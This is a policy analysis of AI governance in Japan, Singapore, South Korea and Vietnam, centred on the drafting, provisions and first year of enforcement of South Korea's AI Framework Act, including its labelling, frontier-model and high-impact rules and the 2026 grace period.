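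The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. That objection concerns the grades and does not explain why four other companies changed their statements on pausing. Anyone can verify those changes by comparing the old and new versions of the policies.

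Companies had a commercial reason to retreat from voluntary commitments. A developer that pauses alone takes all the commercial losses, while its competitors continue and the danger to the public may be almost as great as before. A rule binding all developers would reduce this problem within a country, but it wouldn't stop a foreign competitor.

Laws have already affected the frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to one million dollars each time they violate it. The European Union asks for similar documents under the code that supports its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. The risk of fines also gives companies a reason to make fewer firm promises in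 their frameworks.

### Who reports and who follows the guidelines

Japanese companies have been unusually willing to report on the Hiroshima code. Seventeen organisations published the first reports in April 2025, including seven large or well-known Japanese technology companies: NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks. The others included a preparatory school, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

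The total then grew slowly, reaching 25 by May 2026, according to CAIDP. That month the OECD introduced a shorter version for smaller organisations, and more than 50 pledged to complete it, including six of the seven Japanese companies. Samsung and Naver were not on the OECD's (2026) list of pledges. The next review would include participants that reported by 1 September 2026.

Japanese companies may have taken part partly because their government started the process and had staked its reputation on the code. Companies such as NTT and NEC deal with that government constantly. Nobody seems to have threatened them, and a report also brings publicity for little effort. Still, the turnout looks more like the long-standing cooperation between ministries and industry than a new enthusiasm for reporting. It is also weak evidence about safety, because most of these companies do not build the world's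 most capable models.

It is much harder to tell how many companies follow the national guidelines, because a company can adopt or ignore the Japanese or Singaporean text without informing anyone. When Singapore launched the second edition of its framework in January 2020, the government announced that 15 global companies had adopted the framework, according to a release carried on CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020). That is a small number, and the companies were presumably among the most willing. The figure also came from the framework's promoters, who had no reason to ask whether any of the 15 had changed a product.

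### The baseline at the end of 2024

The table gives the main request in each country's voluntary texts. The frontier models row includes international commitments that apply through a national guideline or through companies based in the country.

| Provision | Japan | Singapore | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | Tell people when AI is in use | Tell people when AI is in use; mark generated content | Notify users in advance of AI use and its risks | Give users technical information; nothing on marking content |
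| Risk assessment | Assess risks according to the company's role | Weigh the likelihood and severity of harm | Prevent dangers in general; no set assessment | Assess safety, security and privacy risks in advance |
| Human oversight | Involve human judgement where appropriate | Match human involvement to the possible harm | Try to let users control a system that has clearly gone wrong | Monitor the system and be able to shut it down |
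| Testing | Check that systems work; outside testing for the most advanced | Use AI Verify or outside testers | No specific tests | Test in a laboratory or other protected environment |
| Incident reporting | Share information on incidents with the most advanced systems | Report incidents involving generative AI | Nothing specific | Nothing on reporting to authorities |
| Frontier models | Follow the Hiroshima code | No danger thresholds | Samsung and Naver promised thresholds and a halt | Nothing |
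| Explanation and redress | Explain the system; name someone responsible | Explain decisions; consider offering a review | Improve transparency; name someone responsible | Explain systems that can affect life, body, privacy or property |

An empty cell in the table affects how to judge a later law. If Vietnam's legislature requires companies to report serious incidents, for example, it creates a new duty, because the 2024 guide contained no such request. If a South Korean statute requires frontier developers to manage risk but not to halt, it gives legal force to part of what Samsung and Naver promised but omits the most demanding part, the promise to halt.

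The baseline also has to stay at the end of 2024, even where companies have since changed their policies. Otherwise a statute could compare well with the promises only because companies had weakened them while the legislature was debating it.

A law may even end a voluntary commitment. The companies that made commitments to the White House said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company could treat its commitments in Asia the same way, and let a modest legal testing requirement replace a more ambitious voluntary one.

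## South Korea writes its AI law, 2020 to January 2026

South Korea's government planned an AI law a year before it published its voluntary ethics standards. Its National AI Strategy of December 2019 promised a legal framework based on the principle "allow first, regulate later", under which companies could launch new products freely and the state would step in only if problems appeared. Park, a law professor in Seoul who has worked on proposals to amend the resulting Act, traces the five years of drafting that followed, during which lawmakers eventually deleted the principle. The science ministry then wrote the detailed rules so narrowly that, by its own account, most of the Act's safety duties applied to nobody when they took effect.

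### Thirty bills and one Act

The ministry had a state agency draft the text, and members of the National Assembly introduced it. South Korean ministries can propose bills themselves, but they often leave this to lawmakers, whose bills don't require a public notice period or an assessment of the regulatory burden. Lawmakers introduced eleven AI bills in the Assembly's 2020–2024 term, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023.

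Civil society groups wanted a law closer to the European one, with bans on some uses of AI. In March 2023 a coalition of them opposed the merged bill, saying it was concerned only with promoting the industry. That August the National Human Rights Commission recommended that the Assembly delete "allow first, regulate later" from the bill and add an assessment of AI's effects on human rights. The bill stalled, then lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

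Lawmakers in the next Assembly introduced nineteen more bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. The science committee merged them on 26 November 2024. By then "allow first, regulate later" had been dropped, and "high-risk AI" had become "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that also soon lapsed. On 17 December the chair of the committee that reviews all bills urged colleagues to pass this one first and fix it later.

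The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December, with overwhelming support from both sides, despite the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law (Choi 2025, *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*). The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

Park attributes the haste to the ministry, which wanted authority over AI before rival agencies could claim it. Officials said informally that they had mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry, and had accepted some regulation to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. In 2021 Park had advised the ministry against copying the European model, so this account of its motives is not neutral. But the law's text is consistent with it, since only six of the 46 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), Articles 31 to 36,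 contain the main duties of companies.

The ministry still had to specify those duties by decree. It missed its own deadline of June 2025 and published a first draft in September, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). It issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, one day before companies had to comply. Alongside the decree were five guidelines on transparency, frontier safety, identifying high-impact AI, the duties that apply to high-impact AI, and impact assessment.

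### Notices and labels

Under Article 31, a company that offers a product or service using generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that it uses AI. It must also label the output of generative AI. If AI-generated sound, images or video are hard to tell from real ones, the company must disclose that AI generated them in a way users can clearly recognise, although it can do this discreetly in a work of art.

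The decree lets a company give the advance notice in its terms of service, in a manual, on the packaging or on a sign in a shop, and leave it out where the use of AI is obvious. Park doubts that such a general disclosure meets the Act's requirement to tell users in advance.

The labeling rules depend on where the content goes. On a chatbot's screen, a logo in the interface is enough. If users can download or share a picture, the picture itself needs a mark, either visible or readable only by machines. A company that chooses a hidden mark must also give one notice that people can read, as Eichen explains in an article for the privacy association IAPP. A realistic fake always needs a mark that people can perceive, and a generated video must show a logo throughout.

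Digital Today reports that the ministry regards watermarks as a minimum safety device against the misuse of deepfakes. The protection is minimal because anyone can crop a logo out of a picture. Article 31 also binds only the companies that provide AI, not the users who make most deepfakes. Lee gives the example of Grok, a model from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would require xAI to label such an image, but the person in the photograph would have to rely on an older law on sexual violence, which sets a sentence of up to five years in prison for making these images in order to distribute them.

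Still, labelling is the part of the Act that companies can follow most easily. The ethics standards of 2020 contained nothing about labelling generated content. Samsung and Naver promised in the Seoul commitments of 2024 to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and the Act requires every provider of generative AI to label what its systems generate.

### Models above 10²⁶ operations

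Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by decree. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, these requirements are meant to prevent major damage if a highly advanced system becomes uncontrollable.

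The Ministry of Science and ICT set the limit at 10²⁶ operations. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the ministry followed international trends, and notes that California uses the same figure while the European Union uses 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb for simple model designs estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of text fragments in the training data. By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters would exceed the limit after training on about 17 trillion fragments.

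The decree sets two further conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect life, safety or basic rights.

Sources disagree about how many models met the test when the law took effect. The ministry believed that no model in South Korea or abroad did, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Park agrees that no South Korean model reached 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These figures are speculative, but if they are roughly right, the ministry must have thought that both models failed one of the other conditions. This was presumably the condition on risk, since it would be hard to argue that the models did not use state-of-the-art technology. The risk condition has no numerical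 test, so the ministry has a lot of freedom to decide whether Article 32 applies to anyone.

Training computation is also becoming a poorer measure of what a model can do. Park points out that newer systems gain much of their ability from the computation they use while answering, which the limit does not count.

According to Eichen, a developer that did qualify would need a group independent of its development and marketing teams to assess risks and update the assessments quarterly. After a serious incident, the developer would have to alert the ministry within 24 hours, report on its response within seven days and on the resolution within 15. Baker Botts mentioned only a seven-day deadline for incidents in its summary of the September draft, so the ministry may have tightened this part. Park, who criticises most of the guidelines for diluting or misdirecting the Act, thinks the ministry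 left the frontier rules largely as lawmakers intended.

### Article 32 beside the Seoul commitments

Samsung and Naver signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit seven months before the Assembly's vote. Park links Article 32 to the declaration that governments adopted at the same summit, and partly to a California bill that the governor vetoed. The table compares Article 32 and the rules under it with the companies' main promises.

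| Promise in Seoul | Article 32 and the rules under it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life, with quarterly updates | Strengthened for models that qualify |
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Nothing | Remains voluntary |
| State in advance what the company will do at a threshold | Prepare measures against each risk, with stricter approval for higher risks; no fixed trigger | Weaker in content, stronger in force |
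| Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard is sufficient | Nothing | Remains voluntary |
| Publish a safety framework | Send results to the ministry | Officials must receive them; the public need not |

The figure of 10²⁶ determines which developers must manage risk, whereas the thresholds promised in Seoul concern how much danger is too much, which Article 32 leaves to the developer. A company could find that its model helps people make biological weapons, record this as a high risk, adopt some measures against it, report them on time and release the model. The ministry would decide whether that satisfied the duty to reduce risk.

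Cooley notes that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. But officials would first have to learn of the danger, whereas under the Seoul promise the company has to stop on its own, before release and if necessary during development.

The law requires more than the Seoul commitments on incident reporting, since its 24-hour deadline has no equivalent among the main promises. None of these rules affects Samsung or Naver, the two South Korean signatories, yet, because no South Korean model is large enough. Both companies promised more in Seoul than the law later required of them.

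### Who counts as an operator

The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators", which develop AI or use a developer's AI to provide products or services. In its guidelines, the ministry decided that the second group excludes businesses such as an employer that screens applicants with bought software. It treats the employer as a "user", the Act's word for those whom operators must inform and protect. Readers had assumed that such businesses were operators, since the European law gives such employers duties of their own.

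Park illustrates the result with hiring software. One company develops it, a start-up resells it, and a third company uses it to recruit job applicants. The developer and the start-up are operators, so they owe notice, explanations and protection to the recruiting company, which chose the software and can protect itself by contract. They owe none of this to the applicants, who may be rejected by mistake. Operators likewise owe these duties to hospitals but not to their patients. Of the duties on high-impact AI, only the impact assessment concerns everyone a system affects, and companies merely have to make an effort to carry it out.

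Digital rights advocates consider this the Act's worst fault. In Kim Seong-i's interview *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* (2026), Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights objects that the law exempts the hospitals and companies that use AI directly. Park, who shares few of the activists' views on European-style regulation, agrees that the law protects the wrong people. He suspects that the ministry's history contributed to this, since its AI division descends from a telecommunications regulator. Protecting subscribers from a phone company makes sense because the company is usually the stronger party. The ministry also wanted to avoid burdening every business that uses AI.

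The ministry gave the developer and the reseller the duties that an employer would have had, so they may have to monitor a system that runs on somebody else's premises. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, it is nearly impossible for it to train the companies that build on the model.

The guidelines advise operators to consider people affected by their systems and to collect their opinions, but this advice has no clear basis in the Act. The guidelines also do not bind judges. Park thinks a court could more naturally read the Act as covering the employer and not the reseller. Until a court rules, a cautious employer has to plan for both readings.

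### Deciding whether AI is high-impact

Article 33 requires an operator to check whether a system is high-impact before offering it. An operator that is unsure can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend the deadline once by another 30 days. Eichen notes that the answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court, so a company that follows it could still lose a lawsuit.

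Under the guideline, a company first checks whether its use of AI falls within an area listed in the Act, then asks whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in that use. For medical devices, the answer to the second question depends on an existing official classification, and only the highest class counts. In many other sectors, it depends on whether a person makes the final decision. A system is usually not high-impact if someone with real authority examines its output and decides, but it probably is if that person merely approves whatever it recommends.

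In CSET's translation, the Act's definition of high-impact AI covers judgements with a significant effect on someone's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments", and does not mention automation. The guideline, however, covers only fully automated hiring. Few employers leave hiring entirely to software, so the guideline excludes most of a category that the Act names. The ministry said in January 2026 that no service in the country was high-impact, though highly autonomous cars could be in future.

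A reasonable argument for the exception is that it rewards companies for keeping a person in charge. But the company itself judges how carefully that person works. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on each rejected application might or might not count as a real reviewer, and the applicant has no way to find out. Employers in New York could avoid that city's hiring law in much the same way.

### Plans, documents and impact assessments

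Once a system is high-impact, Article 34 requires its operators to do the following:

- run a plan for managing its risks
- explain its results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as this is technically feasible
- protect users
- have people supervise it
- keep documents that prove all this

The decree also requires operators to keep the documents for five years and publish the main points on their websites, excluding trade secrets. They must also publish the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system, so an applicant or patient would at least know whom to contact.

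The guideline recommends that developers test a system in varied scenarios and build in an emergency stop. The companies that provide it to users should test it again in its real setting, and let users object to decisions and seek compensation. A company must have a plan, but Article 34 provides only that the minister "may recommend" the detailed measures, so the ministry's view of what belongs in the plan is closer to advice.

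Companies do not have to hire outside testers either. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the government in 2021 to be careful about turning ethical principles into legal rules, and in October 2025 asked it not to make outside certification compulsory. The Act offers state support for testing and certification, and the ministry planned to help companies pay for them.

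The decree also makes compliance easier in two cases. If a developer has already taken the measures on risk, explanation and user protection, a company that provides the system without substantially changing it can rely on those measures. Operators of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors.

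Article 35 says operators "shall endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effects on basic rights before they offer it, an assessment the human rights commission had requested in 2023. The decree lists seven items that an assessment must cover, including the groups affected, the rights at stake and plans to prevent or compensate for harm. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, which gives companies that sell to schools a commercial reason to do the assessment. Companies that sell only to private lenders lack that incentive, and the ministry cannot fine them or order them to carry one out.

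### Foreign companies, investigations and fines

Article 36 requires companies with no office in South Korea to appoint a local representative if they meet any one of three thresholds set by the decree: 1 trillion won in total revenue (about 660 million US dollars), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in the country. The representative submits safety results and helps with requests about high-impact AI. This gives officials somebody to summon, which partly solves the problem of giving guidance to a foreign developer that needs no local licence.

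The ministry weakened this article late in the process. Under the November draft, a foreign company of any size would also have needed a representative if the ministry asked it for data about an incident. The final decree limits this condition to companies the ministry has already fined for ignoring an order, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

Under Article 40 the ministry can demand data, inspect a company and order it to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won. According to the law firms' summaries, the ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users about AI or to appoint a representative, but it has to issue an order first for failures in labelling or in the duties on high-impact AI. Jie's account, that the ministry can fine a company only after it ignores an order, is therefore incomplete.

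For a company whose annual revenue just reaches the threshold of 1 trillion won, the largest possible fine is 0.003 per cent of that revenue. An order to suspend a popular service would cost far more, so whether the law deters companies depends mostly on whether they expect the ministry to issue orders. The ministry had already promised to hold back for at least the first year.

### Empty shell or minimum regulation

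Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, called the September draft "largely an empty shell". He pointed to the delayed fines, the computing threshold ten times Europe's, the high threshold for requiring companies to appoint a representative, and the ministry's decision to add no areas to the high-impact list. He also objected that companies could rely on their developers' compliance. The human rights commission also warned of gaps and loopholes.

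Some of these complaints are weaker than others. California chose the same computing threshold, and a foreign company without a representative still has to label its output. The shortcut for companies that rely on a developer is also narrower than Min suggested. Eichen notes that these companies must still arrange their own human supervision and documents. But Min said little about the two decisions that narrowed the Act most, which were to treat businesses that use AI as users and to leave out most systems where a person has the final say.

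The ministry described its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. It wanted to help a young domestic industry, avoid duplicating other ministries' rules and stay close to international practice. Kim Kyeong-man, the official in charge of AI policy, told reporters that "the legislation didn't pass because it's perfect" but because the country needed a foundation for further discussion. On this view, a framework that applies to few companies still has some value, because the ministry can widen a guideline in weeks if a dangerous product appears, while a new Act would take years.

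Many companies considered even the minimum requirements excessive. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98 per cent of 101 AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* reports that an internet industry association warned within days of the vote that the Act could hold the industry back. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked the Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system. In the Korean version, ITIF argues that the computing threshold, the labels and the high-impact category create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

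So critics who wanted more protection and those who wanted less regulation both expected the Act to create paperwork. The government's own advisers also criticized it. The presidential council on AI strategy, whose legal basis is the Act, found that the Act's regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency".

Min's phrase is too harsh for the transparency rules, which from the first day applied to every company offering a chatbot or image generator in South Korea. It fits the other two parts of the law quite well as they stood in January 2026, since the ministry said that no model met the frontier test and no domestic service was high-impact.

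### The seven provisions under the Act

| Provision | Whom it binds | What they must do | How exactly | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | Providers of generative AI; for the notice, also of high-impact AI | Tell users in advance; mark generated content | Detailed rules for each format | Fine for a missing notice; order for a missing label |
| Risk assessment | Operators of high-impact AI | Run a risk plan; try to assess effects on rights | Contents listed, but no level of acceptable risk | Order over the plan; nothing over the rights assessment |
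| Human oversight | Operators of high-impact AI | Have people supervise the system | Guideline suggests methods; the company sets the criteria | Order |
| Testing | Operators of high-impact AI and frontier developers | Test as part of their wider duties | No pass mark, no compulsory outside tester | Order at most |
| Incident reporting | Frontier developers | Report to the ministry | Exact deadlines; the company defines an incident | Order |
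| Frontier models | Developers that meet three conditions | Manage risks, monitor accidents, report results | One numerical condition and two vague ones | Order |
| Explanation and redress | Operators of high-impact AI | Explain results to users; guideline adds objections and compensation | Only as far as technically feasible | Order |

A company that ignores any of these orders risks the fine.

In every row of the table, the Act has more force than the voluntary texts in place at the end of 2024, and the duty to report incidents to the ministry is new. But the Act leaves out parts of the earlier ethics standards. Under those standards, companies were expected to tell users what risks a product carried, while Article 31 requires them only to state that it uses AI. The standards also covered every kind of AI. A shop whose software sets a different price for each customer is probably outside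 all three parts of the Act, in which case it has no duty under the Act to tell customers about the software. The ministry can still ask it to tell them, because Article 27 provides for official ethics principles.

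## South Korea's first year under the law, 2026

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but for most of that year a company that ignored it had little reason to expect a fine, because the science ministry had begun a grace period on penalties of at least one year. The duties themselves still applied from the first day, as Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, explained in a column for companies, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026).

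### What the grace period suspends

The ministry has generally suspended its use of two powers, fact-finding investigations and administrative fines. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, it can still use both in exceptional cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The suspension does not mention corrective orders, but these are also unlikely because officials would usually have to investigate before they knew what to correct.

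The human rights exception will be hard to apply. Hiring or lending software does harm mostly by treating people unfairly, which could count as a violation of their rights. But a rejected applicant seldom knows that software was responsible, and the ministry might have to investigate just to find out whether the exception applies. The exception will probably work better for fatal accidents and public scandals than for everyday discrimination.

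The promised period is "at least" a year, with no final date. It could end in January 2027, but on 8 December 2026 the Electronic Times, a South Korean technology newspaper, reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, had asked the government to extend it. No investigation, order or fine under the Act appears to have become public by that date.

### What companies asked the help desk

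With penalties on hold, the ministry applied the law largely by answering questions. It set up a free help desk, which it runs through the Korea Software Industry Association, a trade body. Jo Byeo-ri's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, or about 13 a week. Of these, 212 were about notices and labels, and 117 about whether a system was high-impact.

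Most of the interest probably came early. According to a ZDNet Korea headline of 31 March, weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level. Companies may have found the answers they needed, or realised that nobody would fine them that year, but the figures don't show which. Because the figures count questions, they also don't show how many chatbots and image generators carry the required labels.

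The questions do show where the rules were confusing. Companies complained that the required written or spoken notice removed most of the benefit of marking content invisibly. A lawyer quoted by Jo pointed out that the Act itself does not distinguish between visible and invisible marks, and that a model's developer can embed an invisible one more easily than a company that only builds a service on the model.

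About a quarter of the enquiries concerned high-impact AI, although the ministry had said in January that no domestic service belonged in that category. Jo also quotes Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who thinks people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect. Seon wants a statute or decree to define the term, since a ministry notice would make the outcome less predictable.

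A company that wants an official answer can request one through an online service the ministry opened on 22 January. It must first review its own system, then submit a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The help desk gives advice but does not issue official answers. Its published figures do not include how many of the 117 enquiries led to a formal request. That number would be a better sign of whether companies were taking the category seriously.

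Lee Keun-woo advises companies to write down their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked. Lee also advises them to require the developer's supporting documents by contract. This is sensible legal advice, and it fits Edelman's finding that professionals turn vague duties into paperwork. But Lee also warns in the column that if an employee only ever presses an "approve" button, the company's records may prove that the human review was a formality.

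In Lee Kwang-wook's *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), another lawyer at the same firm notes that companies tend to think first of ethics committees and internal rules. He recommends starting instead with a list of every AI system in the company, including tools that staff use without permission. Making this list teaches a company something about its own risks, even if the list is never used.

Evidence on start-ups is weaker. The survey that the Electronic Times cited in December 2026 appears to be the one from a year earlier, in which almost none of 101 start-ups were ready for the law. It describes start-ups before the law could affect them, so it is poor evidence for extending the grace period.

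### A return to administrative guidance?

The ministry publishes guidelines, answers questions and punishes nobody, much like the Japanese and South Korean ministries that once steered industry by request, but the legal position is different. Taiji Sato had every right to import petrol, so his government had to find some other way to stop him. A South Korean company has no right to leave out a required AI notice, and it knows that the ministry may start issuing fines in 2027. The ministry's guidelines are also public, whereas officials often made the old requests to one firm at a time and left no written record.

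In another respect, the law was weaker in its first year than guidance backed by control of credit or water had been. The science ministry plans to spend heavily on computing and on South Korean models, so a company hoping for support may prefer to stay on good terms with it. But there is no sign that officials have tied this support to labels or risk plans. Without such a link, a company could ignore their advice more safely than Sato could.

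So the Act came close to turning back into administrative guidance, but with a possible deadline, and each extension would make that deadline less believable. Japanese employers also had years of notice before the duty to keep older workers became binding, but they knew the date.

### Missing rules and requests from business

The employers' federation complained, reasonably, that the rules were still not final. The ministry had published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and another on the safety of the most advanced systems in July. By 29 October it had finalised neither, according to Busan Ilbo, a regional newspaper. One developer quoted by the federation feared having to rebuild a system designed around provisional criteria.

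Until the ministry finishes the notices, companies can argue that fines would be unfair, but without fines, nobody is in much of a hurry to finish them. The unfairness argument is much weaker for the basic duty to tell users that a service runs on AI, because a company can meet that duty without either notice.

On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large businesses, also sent the ministry 19 proposed changes, several of which would narrow the law. The federation wants the ministry to treat AI that a company uses only internally or shares with its affiliates differently from products for outside customers, unless the AI is high-impact. It also wants a narrower definition of generative AI. The Act's definition covers systems that imitate the structure of their input data, and the federation fears this could include software that only predicts a score or recommends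 a product.

Drug companies want to know whether software that predicts a compound's toxicity counts as a research tool, which would exempt it. The question seems fair, since later trials would normally reveal a mistake at this stage, and companies should not have to rely on a lawyer's guess about whether they are exempt.

At present, developers only have to make an effort to give information to the companies that build on their models. One of the federation's proposals would require them to hand over their plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. In exchange, companies would no longer have to publish how they meet their duties for high-impact AI. The federation says much of this material is secret technical information, which leaves little to publish anyway. Businesses would probably get better information from each other, but patients and job applicants would lose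 one of the few ways they have to learn about these systems.

### Amendments before enforcement

The National Assembly had passed the Act by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. By late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect, the ministry had set up a study group to revise it. The group has about 50 members, divided into panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A ZDNet Korea headline of 27 March listed deepfakes, safety and "deployers" among the subjects under review. Deployers are businesses that use AI on other people, such as employers and hospitals. The ministry's guidelines had excluded them from the main duties.

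The first amendments to take effect concerned the promotion of AI. From 21 July, public bodies had to consider AI products and services first when buying, and the government gained a legal basis for helping people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily. Lee Kwang-wook adds that the changes created an official confirmation scheme for AI products sold to public bodies, separate from the check for high-impact AI.

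In September a smaller group began turning the study group's ideas into legal text. It includes the heads of the panels, because the ministry worried that minutes alone would not convey what members had meant. Where opinions differ sharply, the group may write two versions of an article. It is also discussing AI agents and "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. The ministry planned to move ahead with reforms in the fourth quarter. Seoul Shinmun reported in September that the ministry was revising its guideline on high-impact AI to make the criteria more specific.

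Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August without waiting for the ministry, according to Ahn Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). The table lists the main ones.

| Sponsor | Introduced | Proposed change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | 25 June | Companies set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Tightens |
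| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | 26 June | The law states that companies may train AI on data that is not personal | Loosens |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | 8 July | No label for simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours | Loosens |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | 21 July | Public bodies screen AI for security and control its access to their systems | Tightens |
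| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | 26 July | Developers add machine-readable marks, and service companies add labels that users can recognise | Divides the duty |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | 3 August | The state designates and manages models that endanger national security or public safety | Tightens |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Summer | AI that assigns work or manages staff counts as high-impact | Tightens |

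Kim Sung-won's bill would address a weakness in the Act by letting the state designate a dangerous model even if it fell below the computing threshold. Developers would also no longer decide alone whether the rules covered their models.

Jeon's bill could achieve less than it seems to. If the ministry treated staff management software the way it treats hiring software, the developer would have to explain the system to the employer but not to the worker whose shifts it assigns. The bill would need to make employers responsible as well.

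The exemption for simple editing is reasonable for colours but riskier for backgrounds, because a false background can put a politician at a rally he never attended without altering his face. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill is harder to classify because it relieves service companies of a technical task but might lead users to see more labels than before, since the companies could no longer rely on an invisible mark.

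On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the Assembly's science committee and two were still open for public comment. In late September, the committee was still reviewing a bill to divide the labelling duty, according to Jo.

### The legislative framework of 6 November

On 6 November, the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted a framework to bring order to AI legislation. Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026) describes the framework in detail. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the framework should make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public, according to the Electronic Times.

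Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Framework Act, another existing law, or the rules made under these laws before proposing a new statute. They should clarify existing standards for companies more than they add duties. The framework allows new laws in areas such as defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, and possibly for AI data centres. It also calls for quick legislation when misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, health or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

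These principles favour a bill that clarifies who must label what over one that creates duties for AI agents. Kim Sung-won's bill might qualify as a response to real danger. However, the framework appears to call for new duties only after a danger has materialised, which is late for a model that could cause a disaster.

The framework is itself a kind of soft law. The committee will help ministries use it as a standard for reviewing their bills and will check whether they do, but it cannot stop the Assembly from passing bills that depart from it. Since lawmakers introduce many of the ministries' bills, it may be hard to tell which bills the framework is supposed to restrain.

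### Why the government held back

Industry pressure is the best-documented explanation. Business groups asked for clearer duties and later fines. Eight days after the Federation of Korean Industries published its list of requests, the November framework favoured clarity over new duties. That timing proves little, because the committee must have started work earlier. The ministry had also promised a grace period before the law took effect, so the autumn requests can explain only an extension of it. However, start-ups and internet companies had been complaining since before then.

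In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI down, arguing that slowing down was "an entirely different matter" for a leading country than for one still catching up, according to Park Jong-jin's *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'”* (2026). But he also wanted brakes that worked when there was danger.

The budget suggests that the ministry considered AI performance and infrastructure more urgent than safety and trust. For 2027 it planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on the former and less than 30 billion won (about 20 million US dollars) on the latter, a ratio of 224 to 1, as Park Jong-jin reports in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (2026). The sums would not be equal in any case, because data centres cost far more than inspectors. But an agency needs skilled staff to test whether a lending model is fair, and the safety and trust budget has to cover much else.

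The case for American trade pressure is much weaker. Washington has an obvious interest, since the Act requires large foreign providers to label their output and appoint local representatives. But the International Trade Administration does not complain about these requirements in its advice to exporters. It calls the system "flexible" and tells American companies to prepare notices in Korean. An office that promotes exports would probably write this way whatever trade negotiators were saying in private, so the advice does not rule pressure out. Sim Jae-min's *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went further and recommended South Korea's first year, with its focus on guidance over punishment, as an example for other countries. The recommendation shows that the approach suited a large American company, but not that the company had asked for it.

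A delay in Europe has made it easier for South Korean officials to defend extending the grace period. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Lee Kwang-wook gives December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. A South Korean company can now ask why it should face fines before its European competitors do. The amendment cannot have prompted South Korea's grace period, which started six months earlier, although officials may have seen a delay coming.

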